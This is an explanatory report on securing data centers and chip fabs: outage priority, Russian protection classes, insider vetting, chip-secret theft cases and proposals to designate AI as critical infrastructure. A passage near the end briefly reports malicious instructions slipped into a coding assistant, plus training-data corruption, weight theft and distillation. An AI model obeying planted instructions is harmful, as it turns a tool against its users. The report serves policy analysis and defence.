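### Who gets electricity first

Some descriptions of critical infrastructure status overstate the protection the law provides. The law firm Burness Paull's *UK data centres classed as critical national infrastructure* told clients that data centers would get priority in power failures, but it cites no law for this, and the government's 2024 announcement did not promise it. The priority offered under the Data Centre Covenant is a better place in the queue for a new grid connection, which does not help a data center after a blackout.

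Britain's Electricity Supply Emergency Code covers prolonged electricity shortages. Network companies would cut off areas in rotation for a few hours at a time, sparing individual sites that meet the code's criteria. An operator would have to check whether its building qualified rather than rely on its critical national infrastructure status.

American law guarantees priority repair for some phone and data lines, but not for electricity. After a disaster, the FCC's Telecommunications Service Priority rules require carriers to first repair enrolled lines that support national security or emergency services. Power companies decide which repairs to make first, under state supervision, and usually start with those that restore power to the most customers and to places such as hospitals.

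Large data centers may even come last for power in an emergency. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires new customers that use at least 75 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 average American homes, to install equipment that allows them to be cut off from the grid during an emergency. Texas lawmakers evidently saw big data centers as a burden on a struggling grid as much as a service to protect.

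That approach is right for a training campus, because a paused training run harms only its developer and can usually resume from a saved copy. It could be dangerous for a colocation data center serving hospitals if the generators failed. A priority list based on tenants, like Australia's test for critical data centers, would distinguish between these facilities better than one based on size.

### Russia's three classes

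Russia has tried to rank data centers by the harm an outage would cause. After the Ukrainian strikes of autumn 2026, its digital ministry approved recommendations for protecting data centers from drones, as The Insider reported on the basis of an October 25 article in the newspaper Kommersant. They divide critical data centers into three classes:

- K1: strategic sites whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour;
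- K2: sites that support economically or socially important systems in a region or an industry;
- K3: corporate sites whose loss would mainly affect the company.

The recommendations advise putting strategic data centers that are still under construction underground or in bunkers. Existing sites should be harder to see from the air and have several layers of defence. The protective structures must keep the server halls, cooling and power working, because a bunker would still overheat if its exposed cooling equipment were hit. A central body would coordinate operators with the emergency services, police and military.

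Industry representatives generally told Kommersant that the measures would be effective, and operators have already begun hanging anti-drone nets. Owners could pass this wartime cost on to customers by raising data center prices by up to 10%, even for companies whose own systems are unlikely to be attacked.

The classes are a better guide to harm than Russia's November decree, which treats every commercial operator alike, but they are only recommendations and don't provide air defence. Because they are based on interrupted services, a company's AI training campus would fall into K3 even if it held the country's most valuable model.

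The table applies the British, American and Russian tests to four kinds of site. The entries are inferences from the wording of the rules, because no authority has published decisions on such cases.

| Site | Prohibited place in Britain? | Drone restriction under the FAA proposal? | Russian class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation data center serving hospitals and banks | Only by regulation, or for any hall doing military work | Plausible | K2 |
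| Cloud region running AI models | Only by regulation, or where it runs military systems | Likely | K1 if government depends on it, otherwise K2 |
| AI training campus used by one developer | By regulation, or if it trains models for armed forces | Doubtful | K3 |
| Leading-edge fab | Yes, if it makes chips for military equipment | Plausible | None, since the classes cover only data centers |

### The first call goes to local police

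Police1 notes that the local police who answer the first call may have only a handful of officers on duty, even when the company runs data centers in several states. The company's security plan may not cover how police, firefighters and dispatchers will work together. Someone must have the authority to let firefighters into a locked hall at night, and someone must decide whether to restore service or preserve evidence first.

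Loudoun County, Virginia, has an unusually high concentration of data centers. Its sheriff, Mike Chapman, wants operators, police, fire services and national security agencies to agree on common procedures and then test them, for example by checking whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m. Police1 also argues that operators should help pay for what their sites require, such as joint training or special equipment, and that these talks should start before construction. These arrangements would cost far less than a dedicated armed force, and no country would need a new law for them.

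Designation alone does not provide a commercial data center with guards or air defence in Britain, the EU or the US. The Amazon buildings that Iranian drones hit in the Gulf were in countries with modern air defences. Those systems protect territory as a whole, and when they can't cover everything, military commanders decide which sites to protect.

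## Vetting the people who work at these sites

Guards, fences and flight restrictions don't stop someone with a valid badge, who at a data center or fab could be an engineer, a cleaner or a technician from the firm that services the cooling plant. Employers and governments address this risk by vetting people, which means checking their identity, record and loyalties before or during access to a sensitive job. Critical infrastructure status gives data center operators and chipmakers little help with vetting. Most of the people convicted of stealing chip secrets in recent years would probably have passed a check at hiring, because they started stealing years after they joined.

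### Four levels of check

| Level | What it looks at | Who may run it |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's check | Identity, right to work, previous jobs, references | The employer, or a screening company it pays |
| Criminal-record check | Convictions, in some countries only recent or relevant ones | A state agency, normally with the person's consent |
| Security-file check | Police and intelligence records of links to terrorism, espionage or sabotage | The state alone |
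| Full clearance | All of these, plus finances, family and foreign contacts, often with an interview | The state alone, usually for access to official secrets |

Employers can check references, but they can't search intelligence files or get an employee a security clearance on their own. A government body usually has to sponsor the employee, and it does so when the job involves state secrets. In the EU, data protection law lets private employers view or otherwise handle information about criminal convictions only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it.

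### Article 14 and the data center next door

Under Article 14 of the European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER), national governments must set out when a critical entity may request a background check. The entity can request checks on people in sensitive roles, people with direct or remote access to its premises or control systems, and candidates for such jobs. The check must at least confirm the person's identity and look for convictions relevant to the position. Authorities must also query the records of other member states, which have ten working days to reply.

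Companies can't vet everyone this way. They must give reasons for each request, and the authorities may use the check only to judge whether the person is a security risk to the company. The directive allows governments to draw on intelligence as well but doesn't require it, so a check that meets only the minimum could find an arson conviction but would miss a foreign agent with no criminal record.

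Suppose a technician applies for jobs at a power company and a colocation data center, both of which the government has identified as critical. The power company can request an Article 14 check on the technician, but the data center can't because of the Article 8 exemption.

NIS2 is a weak substitute for Article 14 of CER on staff checks. The Commission's 2024 regulation under NIS2 tells data center companies to verify the backgrounds of people in roles that call for it, "to the extent feasible", and extends this to direct suppliers where applicable. But it gives the companies no access to official records. They can ask only for what national law allows an ordinary employer to request, and they can easily miss a conviction in another member state. Governments could close this gap in national law. Fabs can't use Article 14 either, because CER doesn't cover chipmaking.

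### Germany, the Netherlands and ASML

A German employer can't obtain an applicant's criminal record directly. It can ask the applicant to bring a certificate of conduct, but only if the job justifies the request, and labor courts allow questions only about relevant offenses.

Under Germany's Security Screening Act, the state screens some private employees to prevent sabotage as well as to protect secrets. The anti-sabotage rules cover sensitive posts in facilities that are important for defence or whose failure would endanger many lives or cripple the functioning of the state. Someone in such a post completes a declaration, and the authorities check it against police and intelligence records. A revision of the act adds sections on how these facilities report their sensitive posts. Airports and nuclear plants have their own screening laws.

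A colocation data center would come under the act only if the government treated it as one of these vital facilities. An ordinary fab would probably qualify only through defence work or dangerous chemicals, if at all. Germany's umbrella law on critical facilities adds little here because it exempts data centers from its main duties, and chipmaking is not among the sectors listed in Luther's *KRITIS-DachG Enters into Force* (2026), a law firm's client note.

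In the Netherlands, an employer can require a certificate of conduct for a job. An agency of the justice ministry compares the applicant's record with the demands of the post and decides whether to issue the certificate, so the employer never sees the record. For "positions of trust", jobs whose holders could damage national security, the intelligence service AIVD investigates the person, and the employer may not fill the post without a certificate of no objection from AIVD.

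Dutch ministers can designate positions of trust in private companies, which could include ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines every leading-edge fab uses. But ASML has no publicly known posts of this kind apart from any that might involve state secrets, and designating thousands of engineers would heavily burden both the company and AIVD. In 2025 the government consulted on a separate law to screen people working with sensitive technology, but it was aimed at universities and research institutes. ASML therefore has to rely on references, certificates of conduct and its own monitoring for most of its staff.

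### Australia, Japan and Britain

Australia gives data center operators the most direct route to a security check. AusCheck, a government background-checking service, examines identity, criminal history and the right to work, and obtains a security assessment from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. The operator of a critical data center can use it to check "critical workers", people who have access to essential components and whose absence or misconduct could seriously damage the site. The definition includes contractors and subcontractors.

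An operator's risk program must include a way to judge whether critical workers are suitable, but the operator can use its own process instead of AusCheck. AusCheck reports its findings, and the operator decides whether to give the person access. A training campus that fails Australia's customer test can't use AusCheck unless a minister declares the campus critical.

Japan's clearance system is newer and has a different purpose. A law passed in May 2024 and in force since May 2025 protects sensitive economic security information held by the government, for example about weaknesses in infrastructure or supply chains. Officials assess the people who need to see it, including employees of approved companies. With the person's consent, they look at links to espionage and terrorism, criminal history, past mishandling of information, drug and alcohol use, mental health and finances, and collect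 details such as the nationality of close relatives. A clearance lasts up to ten years.

Japanese law doesn't let a chipmaker ask the state to vet engineers who handle the company's own process recipes, because those are not government information. When the state does assess an employee, the employer learns the result but can't use it for other purposes, such as deciding promotions. These limits protect employees from having their private lives examined for commercial reasons, but they leave a fab's most valuable secrets outside the scheme.

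In Britain, employers on government contracts commonly apply the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, right to work, recent employment and unspent convictions. Above it are three levels of state vetting: a counter-terrorist check, a security check for regular access to secret material, and developed vetting, which includes a long interview. These depend on sponsorship, and a company can't request them for its own purposes. A data center technician might need one because a government customer keeps secret systems in the hall, while a colleague who looks after a bank's servers in the next hall does not.

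A lead department could sponsor checks for selected data center posts, as happens in other sectors, but critical national infrastructure status doesn't require it to.

### American clearances and export licenses

Some American chip plants employ people with security clearances. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits "trusted suppliers" to make chips for sensitive military uses. These companies need clearances for the facility and for employees in the relevant roles. Normally only US citizens can hold a personnel clearance. A plant that makes both military and commercial chips can therefore have cleared and uncleared staff in the same building. A fab that only makes AI chips for private customers can't get clearances because it has no government sponsor.

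Export law applies to far more engineers. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US, this counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The company may need a license before the employee can begin work. Permanent residents of the US and people with refugee or asylum status are exempt.

Export licensing keeps technology from some people whom a foreign government could pressure, but it screens for nationality rather than conduct, so employers can't use it to judge who is trustworthy. A Chinese citizen on a work visa at an Arizona fab may wait months for a license to see a controlled process that a colleague with a US passport can see on the first day, even if a rival company has offered to pay the colleague for it.

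### The chemical-site program that reached fabs

The closest the US has come to mandatory security vetting in private industry was under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007 and lapsed in July 2023. The program covered any site with enough of certain dangerous chemicals, whatever the site produced. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007), a facility that held a listed chemical above the threshold had to submit an online survey, and officials then decided whether the site was high-risk.

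CFATS did cover fabs if they met these tests. The Guam Department of Labor's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* names "semiconductor fabrication sites" among the regulated facilities, and CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Covered Chemical Facilities* lists electronics among the industries. The thresholds were low enough that many chipmakers had to report. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* gives a theft threshold of 400 pounds for concentrated nitric acid, which chipmakers commonly use. That is roughly 130 liters, less than a standard drum. But only a minority of the sites that reported were then given security duties, and no public list shows which fabs were among them. Few data centers would have qualified, since they don't usually store these chemicals in bulk.

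CISA's *CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standard (RBPS) 12(iv)* describes four checks that high-risk sites had to run on employees and unescorted visitors with access to restricted areas or critical assets: identity, criminal history, the right to work and terrorist ties. Employers could do the first three with ordinary commercial and government services, but they needed the state to check for terrorist ties because the terrorist watchlist is not public.

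GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how vetting worked at high-risk chemical sites. From 2015, a company could send names and dates of birth to CISA, rely on vetting by another part of the Department of Homeland Security, or check a federal credential electronically or by eye. When the program lapsed, about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities (some 7%) had high-risk status, and CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people, an average of about 156 per site.

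Continuous checking meant that the government could spot an employee who was added to the watchlist after being hired. According to CISA, the program identified "more than 10" individuals with possible terrorist ties over its lifetime, or about one for every 50,000 people under continuous vetting at the end. Nobody knows how many people the checks discouraged from applying. The program cost the federal government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or at most $400,000 per possible match. That is cheap if even one match would have led to an attack on a store of chemicals, though companies also paid to comply.

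Congress had to renew the program every few years. In 2023 the House voted overwhelmingly to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul objected and the Senate did not, Quartz reported. Paul argued that such rules favor big companies by making it harder for new ones to enter the market. CISA had been checking about 9,000 names a month. At that rate, about 360,000 names would have gone unchecked by the end of November 2026.

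Chemical companies and CISA officials told GAO that losing the checks was the most serious security problem since the lapse. In September 2026 GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary checks and ask Congress for authority if needed. The Department of Homeland Security disagreed, even though its own officials had said the gap posed significant risks. CISA had cited unpredictable demand, limited resources and data privacy. These are real problems, but the old program's budget suggests that the checks need not cost much.

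Reviving the CFATS checks would do little to protect a fab's secrets. CFATS was meant to keep terrorists away from chemicals, so it covered people who could reach the tanks or the systems controlling them. A process engineer who could copy a recipe with just a login might not have required a check. Even if checked, an engineer selling secrets to a competitor wouldn't appear on a terrorist watchlist.

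### What chipmakers and Asian governments do after hiring

Chipmakers put most of their effort into watching and restricting people who already work for them. They divide production recipes so that few engineers see a whole process, and they log who opens and prints files. In sensitive areas, they restrict phones or disable phone cameras, and guards may search bags at the exit. When engineers resign, companies review their recent downloads and remind them of their duty of confidentiality. Contracts may bar them from joining a competitor for a time, though courts don't always enforce such clauses.

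Since 2022, Taiwan's National Security Act has allowed up to 12 years in prison for stealing "national core key technologies" for a foreign power. The maximum is lower for taking them to use abroad without authorization. A separate law requires some people who work with these technologies to get government approval before traveling to China. It applies to staff of organizations that receive enough government funding or commissions, and continues for up to three years after they leave the job. Violators can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million (about US$60,000 to US$320,000). The travel rule may not cover an engineer on a privately funded project, even if the project is more advanced than a subsidized one.

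South Korea relies more on contracts. Under its 2022 law on strategic industries, a company with a protected technology can, with the government's approval, designate key specialists and sign agreements that limit their work for foreign competitors after they leave. The company can also ask the government for records of when these specialists enter and leave the country. The records could show, for example, that a recently retired engineer flies to the same Chinese city every month, which a background check 20 years earlier could not have shown.

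These powers intrude more deeply into private life than a criminal-record check. A travel rule restricts many innocent employees to slow down the few who might leak information, and it can't stop a leak through an encrypted message. Its main use may be to provide evidence, because an undeclared trip is easier to prove than a conversation.

### The theft cases

TSMC detected irregularities, investigated internally and reported the matter to the authorities on July 8, 2025. Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people (Fortune, 2025). The central figure, Chen Li-ming, had worked at TSMC's Fab 12 before moving to the marketing department of the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines. Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information about the etching equipment used in TSMC's 2-nanometer process, its most advanced. According to prosecutors, the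 colleagues photographed the information, and Tokyo Electron used it to improve its machines and win orders.

Prosecutors charged Chen and two TSMC engineers in August 2025 with stealing trade secrets and taking core technologies for use abroad. They sought sentences of 14, nine and seven years, according to the Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026). On April 27, 2026, the court sentenced them to ten, three and two years in prison. Another TSMC employee received six years, and a Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee received a ten-month suspended sentence. On July 30, the Supreme Court rejected appeals by two former TSMC employees, making their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

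The Japanese company's Taiwanese subsidiary was fined NT$150 million (US$4.8 million), suspended on condition that it pay NT$100 million to TSMC and the rest to the treasury. Prosecutors said the subsidiary had not supervised Chen properly and that its cloud storage still held TSMC secrets. The case was the first against a company under the National Security Act.

Vetting at hiring would almost certainly not have prevented this leak. Nothing in the public account suggests that the engineers joined TSMC to steal, and Chen made the requests after leaving. A further check by Tokyo Electron would have found an experienced engineer with useful contacts, which were presumably part of Chen's appeal. TSMC's monitoring uncovered the leak, but the requests had begun about two years before the complaint.

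South Korean cases also tend to involve people with long careers. A former Samsung department head moved to the Chinese memory maker CXMT in 2016, and prosecutors accused him of taking Samsung's 18-nanometer memory technology with him. A Seoul court sentenced him to seven years in February 2025. That December, prosecutors indicted ten people over leaks of a more advanced Samsung process to CXMT. They said one former researcher had copied hundreds of production steps into a notebook by hand. Screening Samsung's young recruits could not have identified these people, and file monitoring has trouble detecting handwritten copies.

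In 2022, shortly before leaving for Huawei, a Chinese employee who had worked at SK hynix for about nine years printed thousands of pages about chip production and took them out of the office in batches. A South Korean court sentenced her to 18 months in November 2024. A review of her printing in her final week would have been a far more precise test than a nationality rule, which would have kept her out along with every other Chinese applicant.

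In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a firm founded by former employees of ASML's American subsidiary, had stolen software, and awarded ASML $223 million. A judge later raised the total to $845 million, but XTAL had already filed for bankruptcy. In February 2023, ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years for passing information from ASML and the chipmaker NXP to a contact in Russia, in breach of sanctions.

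The last case is the only one where an intelligence check might have helped, and only if the services already knew about the contact. The engineer had worked in the Dutch chip industry for years before his arrest in 2024. A check on his first day would have found a Russian passport and a good professional record. Periodic checks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 might have had a better chance.

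Data center secrets have leaked in a similar way. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files to a personal account in 2022, while planning a career with Chinese companies. According to prosecutors, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if Ding was there. Vetting before Ding was hired would probably have found nothing, but a company that compared badge records with travel and file uploads might have noticed the theft sooner.

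### How many insiders join with bad intentions

These cases are few and well publicized, but broader British evidence supports the same conclusion. A 2013 study by the forerunner of NPSA examined a little over 120 insider cases and found that 76% were "self-initiated", meaning that employees saw an opportunity once they had the job. Only 6%, or about seven cases, involved deliberate infiltration by people who had joined in order to do harm, so even a perfect test of intentions at hiring would have prevented only those.

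The 6% figure understates the value of vetting in two ways. Many employers in the study presumably did some vetting already, which would have kept other infiltrators out of the data. A skilled foreign agent is also less likely to be caught than an employee who steals for money. Infiltration is rare among the insiders whom employers catch, but the study can't show that it is rare overall. It does show that a good check at hiring would not prevent most of the known cases.

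People can become a security risk after they are hired. NPSA's *Understanding insider threats* (2015) lists warning signs such as personal problems and declining work, but also employer failings such as poor management and ineffective complaints procedures. *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, an assessment by the country's security service (NZSIS), describes insiders who developed a grievance or acted after a period of pressure, but stresses that very few employees become a threat. Managers are often better placed than investigators to notice such changes, provided staff can report a worry about a colleague without ruining that person's career.

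### Objections to wider vetting

Rules meant to stop foreign espionage can easily lead to discrimination against foreigners. In 2022, the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, after criticism that it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin. Employers can also misapply export controls. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the department's claim that the company's export compliance checks had required unnecessary documents from lawful permanent residents.

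Nationality is also a poor predictor in these cases. The TSMC secrets went from local engineers to the local arm of a Japanese supplier, and the former Samsung department head was Korean. Foreign ties still matter, because governments put pressure on citizens abroad, sometimes through their relatives. Asking everyone in a sensitive post the same questions about outside jobs, payments and foreign contacts is fairer than excluding a nationality, and would also have been relevant to the employees who leaked at home.

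The chip industry can't spare many workers. TSMC delayed the opening of its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and an American industry group has forecast a shortfall of 67,000 chip workers in the US by 2030. About 40% of ASML's employees in the Netherlands come from abroad. Criminal-record checks that take two weeks would hardly slow recruitment, but full clearances can take many months and usually exclude foreigners. Requiring full clearances for everyone in a fab would make it more secure but leave it short of staff.

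Contractors are the more serious gap. The British definition of an insider, in NPSA's *Insider risk mitigation digital learning*, includes anyone who has, or once had, authorized access or inside knowledge. Guidance from its predecessor, CPNI (2021), mentions contractors, volunteers and people in the supply chain. A fab needs engineers from its equipment makers, and a data center needs electricians and cooling specialists who may work at several companies' sites in one week. Site operators often know these people only by the name on a work order. CER's staff rules cover contractors and CFATS covered unescorted visitors, but neither applies to a European data center or an American fab today.

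Permanent employees committed 88% of the acts in the 2013 study, but that figure can't be used to compare the risk per person from employees and contractors, because the study doesn't show what share of the workforce were contractors or how closely anyone watched them. A portable check, which lets a technician cleared for one site work at another, would cost less than having ten operators repeat it. Operators could then focus on escorting people who have no check.

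The last objection is that governments justify vetting at infrastructure sites largely by the danger of sabotage, but most of the evidence from chipmakers is about theft. In the 2013 study, physical sabotage and computer sabotage each made up about 2% of cases, or roughly five cases in total. Most of the others involved leaking information or abusing a company's procedures, often for money.

The best-known evidence on saboteurs comes from the U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center's *Insider Threat Study*, which examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. Most of the attackers wanted revenge, usually after a dispute or dismissal, and more than half were former employees or contractors at the time of the attack. About 30% had an arrest record, but this is weak support for criminal-record checks because about 30% of young Americans have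 been arrested by the age of 23.

The study warns that companies under-report insider attacks because the damage is too small to prosecute, the evidence is thin or they fear bad publicity. Security Magazine's *Refining Insider Threat Profiles* adds that a company may find it convenient to blame a disgruntled employee, so revenge could be over-represented as a motive. The article still notes that warning signs preceded many attacks. A colocation company protects itself better against a disgruntled employee by canceling a dismissed technician's badge and remote login immediately than by checking the technician's record more closely before hiring.

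## The case for designating AI hardware sites, and the objections

Existing rules give data centers and chip fabs little help against insiders, drones or blackouts. In the summer of 2026, two Washington organizations proposed formal designation as the remedy. Their argument has four steps:

1. Losing these sites would do grave harm.
2. Owners left alone protect them too little.
3. Designation brings protection that the sites would otherwise lack.
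4. The costs of designation are acceptable.

All four conditions must hold at the same site. An outage at a cloud region can hurt thousands of businesses within minutes, but that does not justify designating a training campus, even if it uses the same chips.

### A sector for data centers, or for all of AI

*Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the think tank American Security Project, covers only data centers. It counts more than 440 federal uses of AI that serve as the main basis for decisions with significant effects on citizens or national security. AI agents also handle tasks in banking, transport and health care, so a failure at one data center could disrupt services that seem unrelated to computing. Customers would struggle to move their work elsewhere, because only about 1% of data center capacity is available. No single agency is responsible for studying the risk, working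 with the industry and leading the response to an attack.

The think tank wants President Trump to make AI data centers the 17th critical infrastructure sector by amending NSM-22, the 2024 memorandum that lists the other 16. CISA would lead the sector and publish minimum cybersecurity standards. A permanent group of agencies would map how data centers depend on water, power and communications, and run joint exercises. The think tank estimates that better cyber and physical defenses would cost at least $2 billion by 2030, or 0.4% of the $500 billion in extra computing investment it also calls for. The $2 billion figure is rough because it comes from a property adviser's guide to data center prices.

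The American Security Project would limit the sector to the largest sites. It takes its threshold, more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand dedicated to AI, from a July 2025 executive order on permits. That threshold fits the argument for designation badly. It would almost never cover a colocation data center serving hospitals, and it would exclude many of the buildings in an ordinary cloud region. It would cover a training campus, though few people outside the company depend on one from day to day.

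The think tank also describes lead agencies as having authority to set minimum security requirements, but sector status alone does not give them that power.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, published *The Invisible Backbone* in August. The paper covers a much wider sector: AI developers, their data centers, chip designers and fabs, and the platforms that deliver AI to users. In the paper, Jessica Maksimov uses four tests that CISA has proposed for any new sector. The sector must be coherent, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and it must benefit from closer coordination with government.

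Maksimov argues that AI passes all four. A handful of companies build the models that everyone else relies on, so a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it. In July 2025, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. Attackers can also corrupt training data, steal model weights, or copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. AI companies have commercial reasons to protect themselves, but that protection doesn't extend beyond the firm, and Maksimov doubts any of them can hold off a hostile state alone.

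In 2024, the Biden administration considered and rejected new critical infrastructure sectors for space and the bioeconomy (industries that use living organisms and biological data). Officials said that space was already part of many sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. Maksimov argues that AI is different because no existing agency regulates its risks on the scale required, and because threats such as corrupted training data have no parallel elsewhere.

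The reply is stronger for models than for buildings. A flawed model does the same harm wherever it runs, and a fence won't contain it. The building that houses it faces fire, power cuts and intruders, like any other data center. The unusual threats are therefore a reason to regulate AI developers, but they have little bearing on whether to designate the sites that house the computers.

Maksimov's other recommendations would probably matter more than the designation. Congress would direct CISA to set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centers and then develop enforceable standards with the companies. The intelligence agencies would assess threats to the industry and share what they can. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund security technology that companies can't yet buy.

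Two former officials expect some form of designation but doubt that creating a new sector would be simple. One of them, Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, said in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that frontier models would one day be covered, perhaps through existing sectors. But he predicted a turf war over which agency would lead, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have been prominent in AI policy. Efforts to give space its own sector had been "as complicated as trying to find an owner".

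Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects the government to eventually designate data center operators and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as critical infrastructure. But he doubts the value of copying the present model, because the 16 existing sectors work so differently from one another that telling a 17th to work like the rest would mean little.

### Harm from outages and harm from theft

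Most of the evidence of harm in both reports comes from AI in daily use, where losing a cloud region causes immediate disruption. The harm will grow as AI agents take over more work, particularly at companies that no longer have staff who can do it themselves. Customers could switch to another provider's model, but only if their software allows it and the other provider has spare capacity.

Maksimov notes that losing as little as 0.1% of the data packets moving between machines can stall a training run, but even destroying a training campus would mainly delay the developer's next model. That would be a strategic setback for a government that wants its companies to stay ahead, but it should not count as the loss of an essential service.

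Theft from a training campus could do more lasting harm, because no backup can undo it. A rival state that copied a leading model's weights would skip the cost of training and could remove the safeguards. But stolen weights lose value as better models appear. The severity of the harm depends on what the model can do, so a campus that didn't need protection one year may deserve it the next.

Disruption at a leading-edge fab meets the harm test after weeks or months, while disruption at a colocation data center serving hospitals and banks meets it within minutes.

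### What owners would pay for anyway

An owner has reason to buy security when it expects to save more than the security costs. It ignores losses that fall on others unless a contract, a court or a regulator makes it pay for them. As a hypothetical example of how this incentive varies between sites, suppose a security measure costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disabling attack from 2% to 1%.

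- At a colocation data center, an attack would cost the landlord $200 million, and its tenants and their customers $1.8 billion. The measure saves the landlord an average of $2 million a year, so the landlord declines it. Society as a whole would have saved $20 million.
- At a training campus, an attack would cost the developer $1.5 billion and everyone else $100 million. The measure saves the developer $15 million a year, so it pays without being told to.
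- If the danger at the campus is theft, the developer might lose only $500 million, because it keeps its own copy and most of its customers, while the country loses $4.5 billion. The measure now saves the developer $5 million a year and the country as a whole $50 million. The developer declines.

A developer can spend enough to keep its computers running but too little to keep spies out. Tenants of a colocation data center can narrow this gap by demanding better protection in their contracts and paying higher rents for it, but people who depend on the data center indirectly, such as patients of a hospital whose systems run there, have no say in those contracts.

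The evidence on security spending is old, but it supports this argument. A 2011 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that a company's own cost-benefit analysis was the most important factor in its security investment. Many owners also believed that the government would, or should, cover the wider costs of a terrorist attack. Cloud companies are a partial counterexample, since they built separate zones and backup tools before anyone required them to. In the Gulf, though, customers who had kept data in a single zone lost access to it for months.

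Nobody knows how often intruders get into American data centers, because owners generally don't have to report it. The American Security Project sees this as a reason for regulation. It is also a reason for caution about claims that owners do too little, since few reports could mean either concealment or few intrusions. Requiring owners to report intrusions would cost little and help settle the question.

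### Has designation made anything safer?

Evidence on the effects of designation is thin, partly because governments have seldom measured results. The European Union's 2008 directive is the clearest case of designation with limited effect. By the 2019 evaluation, governments had designated fewer than 100 facilities under it, nearly all in energy. Operators had to write security plans and appoint liaison officers, but some countries already had similar national rules, so the directive's own effect is hard to isolate. A 2013 review by the European Commission found too little attention to links between sectors, according to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation. When it proposed a replacement, the Commission acknowledged in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2020)829* (2020) that the requirements on operators and the help they got from governments also varied between countries.

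American audits mostly show that officials know little about whether their protection programs work. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told lawmakers that the Department of Homeland Security did not systematically record whether companies improved their security after its surveys. In 2023 GAO found that only one of the agencies that lead critical infrastructure sectors, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures to track whether its work was effective. A separate 2013 study found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had strong groups of companies active in protecting infrastructure.

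Critical infrastructure designation doesn't by itself give a sector a working information sharing center. Food and agriculture is a designated sector, but its center opened in 2002, closed in 2008 because too few companies used it, and returned under that name only in 2023.

Binding rules have a better record. The British government's second review of the 2018 cyber security regulations, published in 2022, found that just over half of the operators of essential services had updated or strengthened their policies and processes in the four years since the rules began. Nearly half had not, and better policies don't prove that a system is harder to break into.

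The closest American precedent for physical protection is CIP-014, a mandatory standard for the power grid. In April 2013, gunmen hit 17 transformers at a California substation, causing more than $15 million in damage, though grid operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power transmission, ordered the standard in March 2014 and approved it that November.

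Under CIP-014, an owner of large transmission substations must assess which of them could cause instability or cascading failures across the grid if disabled. An unaffiliated expert checks the assessment. For the substations that qualify, the owner must evaluate the threats, write a physical security plan and have an outside party review it. The standard doesn't prescribe walls, cameras or guards, so protection can differ from site to site.

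In December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, many of them for days. CIP-014 is not meant to prevent local outages like this one. Utilities told the Energy Department of 163 physical attacks and threats that year, 77% more than in 2021. NERC, which writes the grid standards, then reviewed CIP-014 and reported in April 2023 that some owners' risk assessments were inconsistent, but it recommended against extending the standard to more substations.

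The rise in attacks doesn't show that CIP-014 failed, because most substations fall outside it. No large cascading blackout from sabotage has tested the sites it covers. The standard did make owners identify their most important substations and submit their reasoning to an outside reviewer. No rule requires owners of American data centers to do the same for their sites.

Binding rules can also lead owners to remove a danger. In the early years of the chemical-site program that lapsed in 2023, the Department of Homeland Security said more than 3,000 facilities had removed, reduced or changed their holdings of dangerous chemicals. A strict rule on model weights might have a similar effect if it led developers to keep fewer copies in fewer places.

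Voluntary help depends on CISA's staffing, which has begun to recover from cuts. In late November 2026 the White House said the agency had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to add over 400 more, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. New staff need time to learn an industry, and they will have to divide their time between data centers and places like water plants and hospitals, which have less money to protect themselves.

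### Can rules about service protect secrets?

Most critical infrastructure law is meant to keep services running, but some of its measures, such as door controls, visitor logs and contractor checks, also hinder thieves.

Some ways of exploiting AI hardware don't involve entering the building. Maksimov cites a Chinese university with links to the state that used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips rented through Amazon's cloud. Distillation also works through the ordinary service that paying customers use. Site rules can't stop either practice, so preventing them calls for checks on customers and limits on suspicious patterns of use.

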